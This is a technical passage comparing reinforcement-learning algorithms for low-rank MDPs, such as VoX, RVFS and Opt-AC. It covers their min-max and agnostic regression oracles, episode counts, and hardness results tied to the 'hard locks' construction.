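VoX, which Mhammedi, Block, Foster and Rakhlin introduced in 2023, works in low-rank MDPs with episodic access. It does not need a model of the observations, so it requires a known class for φ but not for ν. Like MOFFLE and BRIEE, it relies on a min-max oracle, which here has to find features that predict well even for the worst label function. The true features do so because, as in a linear MDP, the mean of any function of the next observation is linear in φ(x, a).

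In the hard locks, a label function that exposes wrong features has to separate D⁺ from D⁻, and no fast algorithm can find one. VoX therefore has the same difficulty in its maximization step that Opt-AC has in fitting its model. VoX also needs more episodes, which *Breaking the Computational Barrier* lists as proportional to d⁹, compared with d³ for Opt-AC.

RVFS uses resets to avoid the min-max problem, but it needs an agnostic regression oracle that can also penalize different errors differently. Tiegel showed that agnostically learning threshold functions is hard under the same assumption that makes the locks hard. This doesn't prove that RL in low-rank MDPs requires agnostic regression. Rohatgi and Foster note that the two hardness results have the same source, but neither provides a general reduction from agnostic regression to RL.

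They also suggest using oracles that learn weight functions. In the maze with the sensor, such an oracle would have to recognize the light as well as the room, and PCR could then group images by its predictions. But no fast algorithm can provide this oracle for the hard locks, because the ratio of an observation's probabilities under D⁺ and D⁻ shows which of the two it probably came from.
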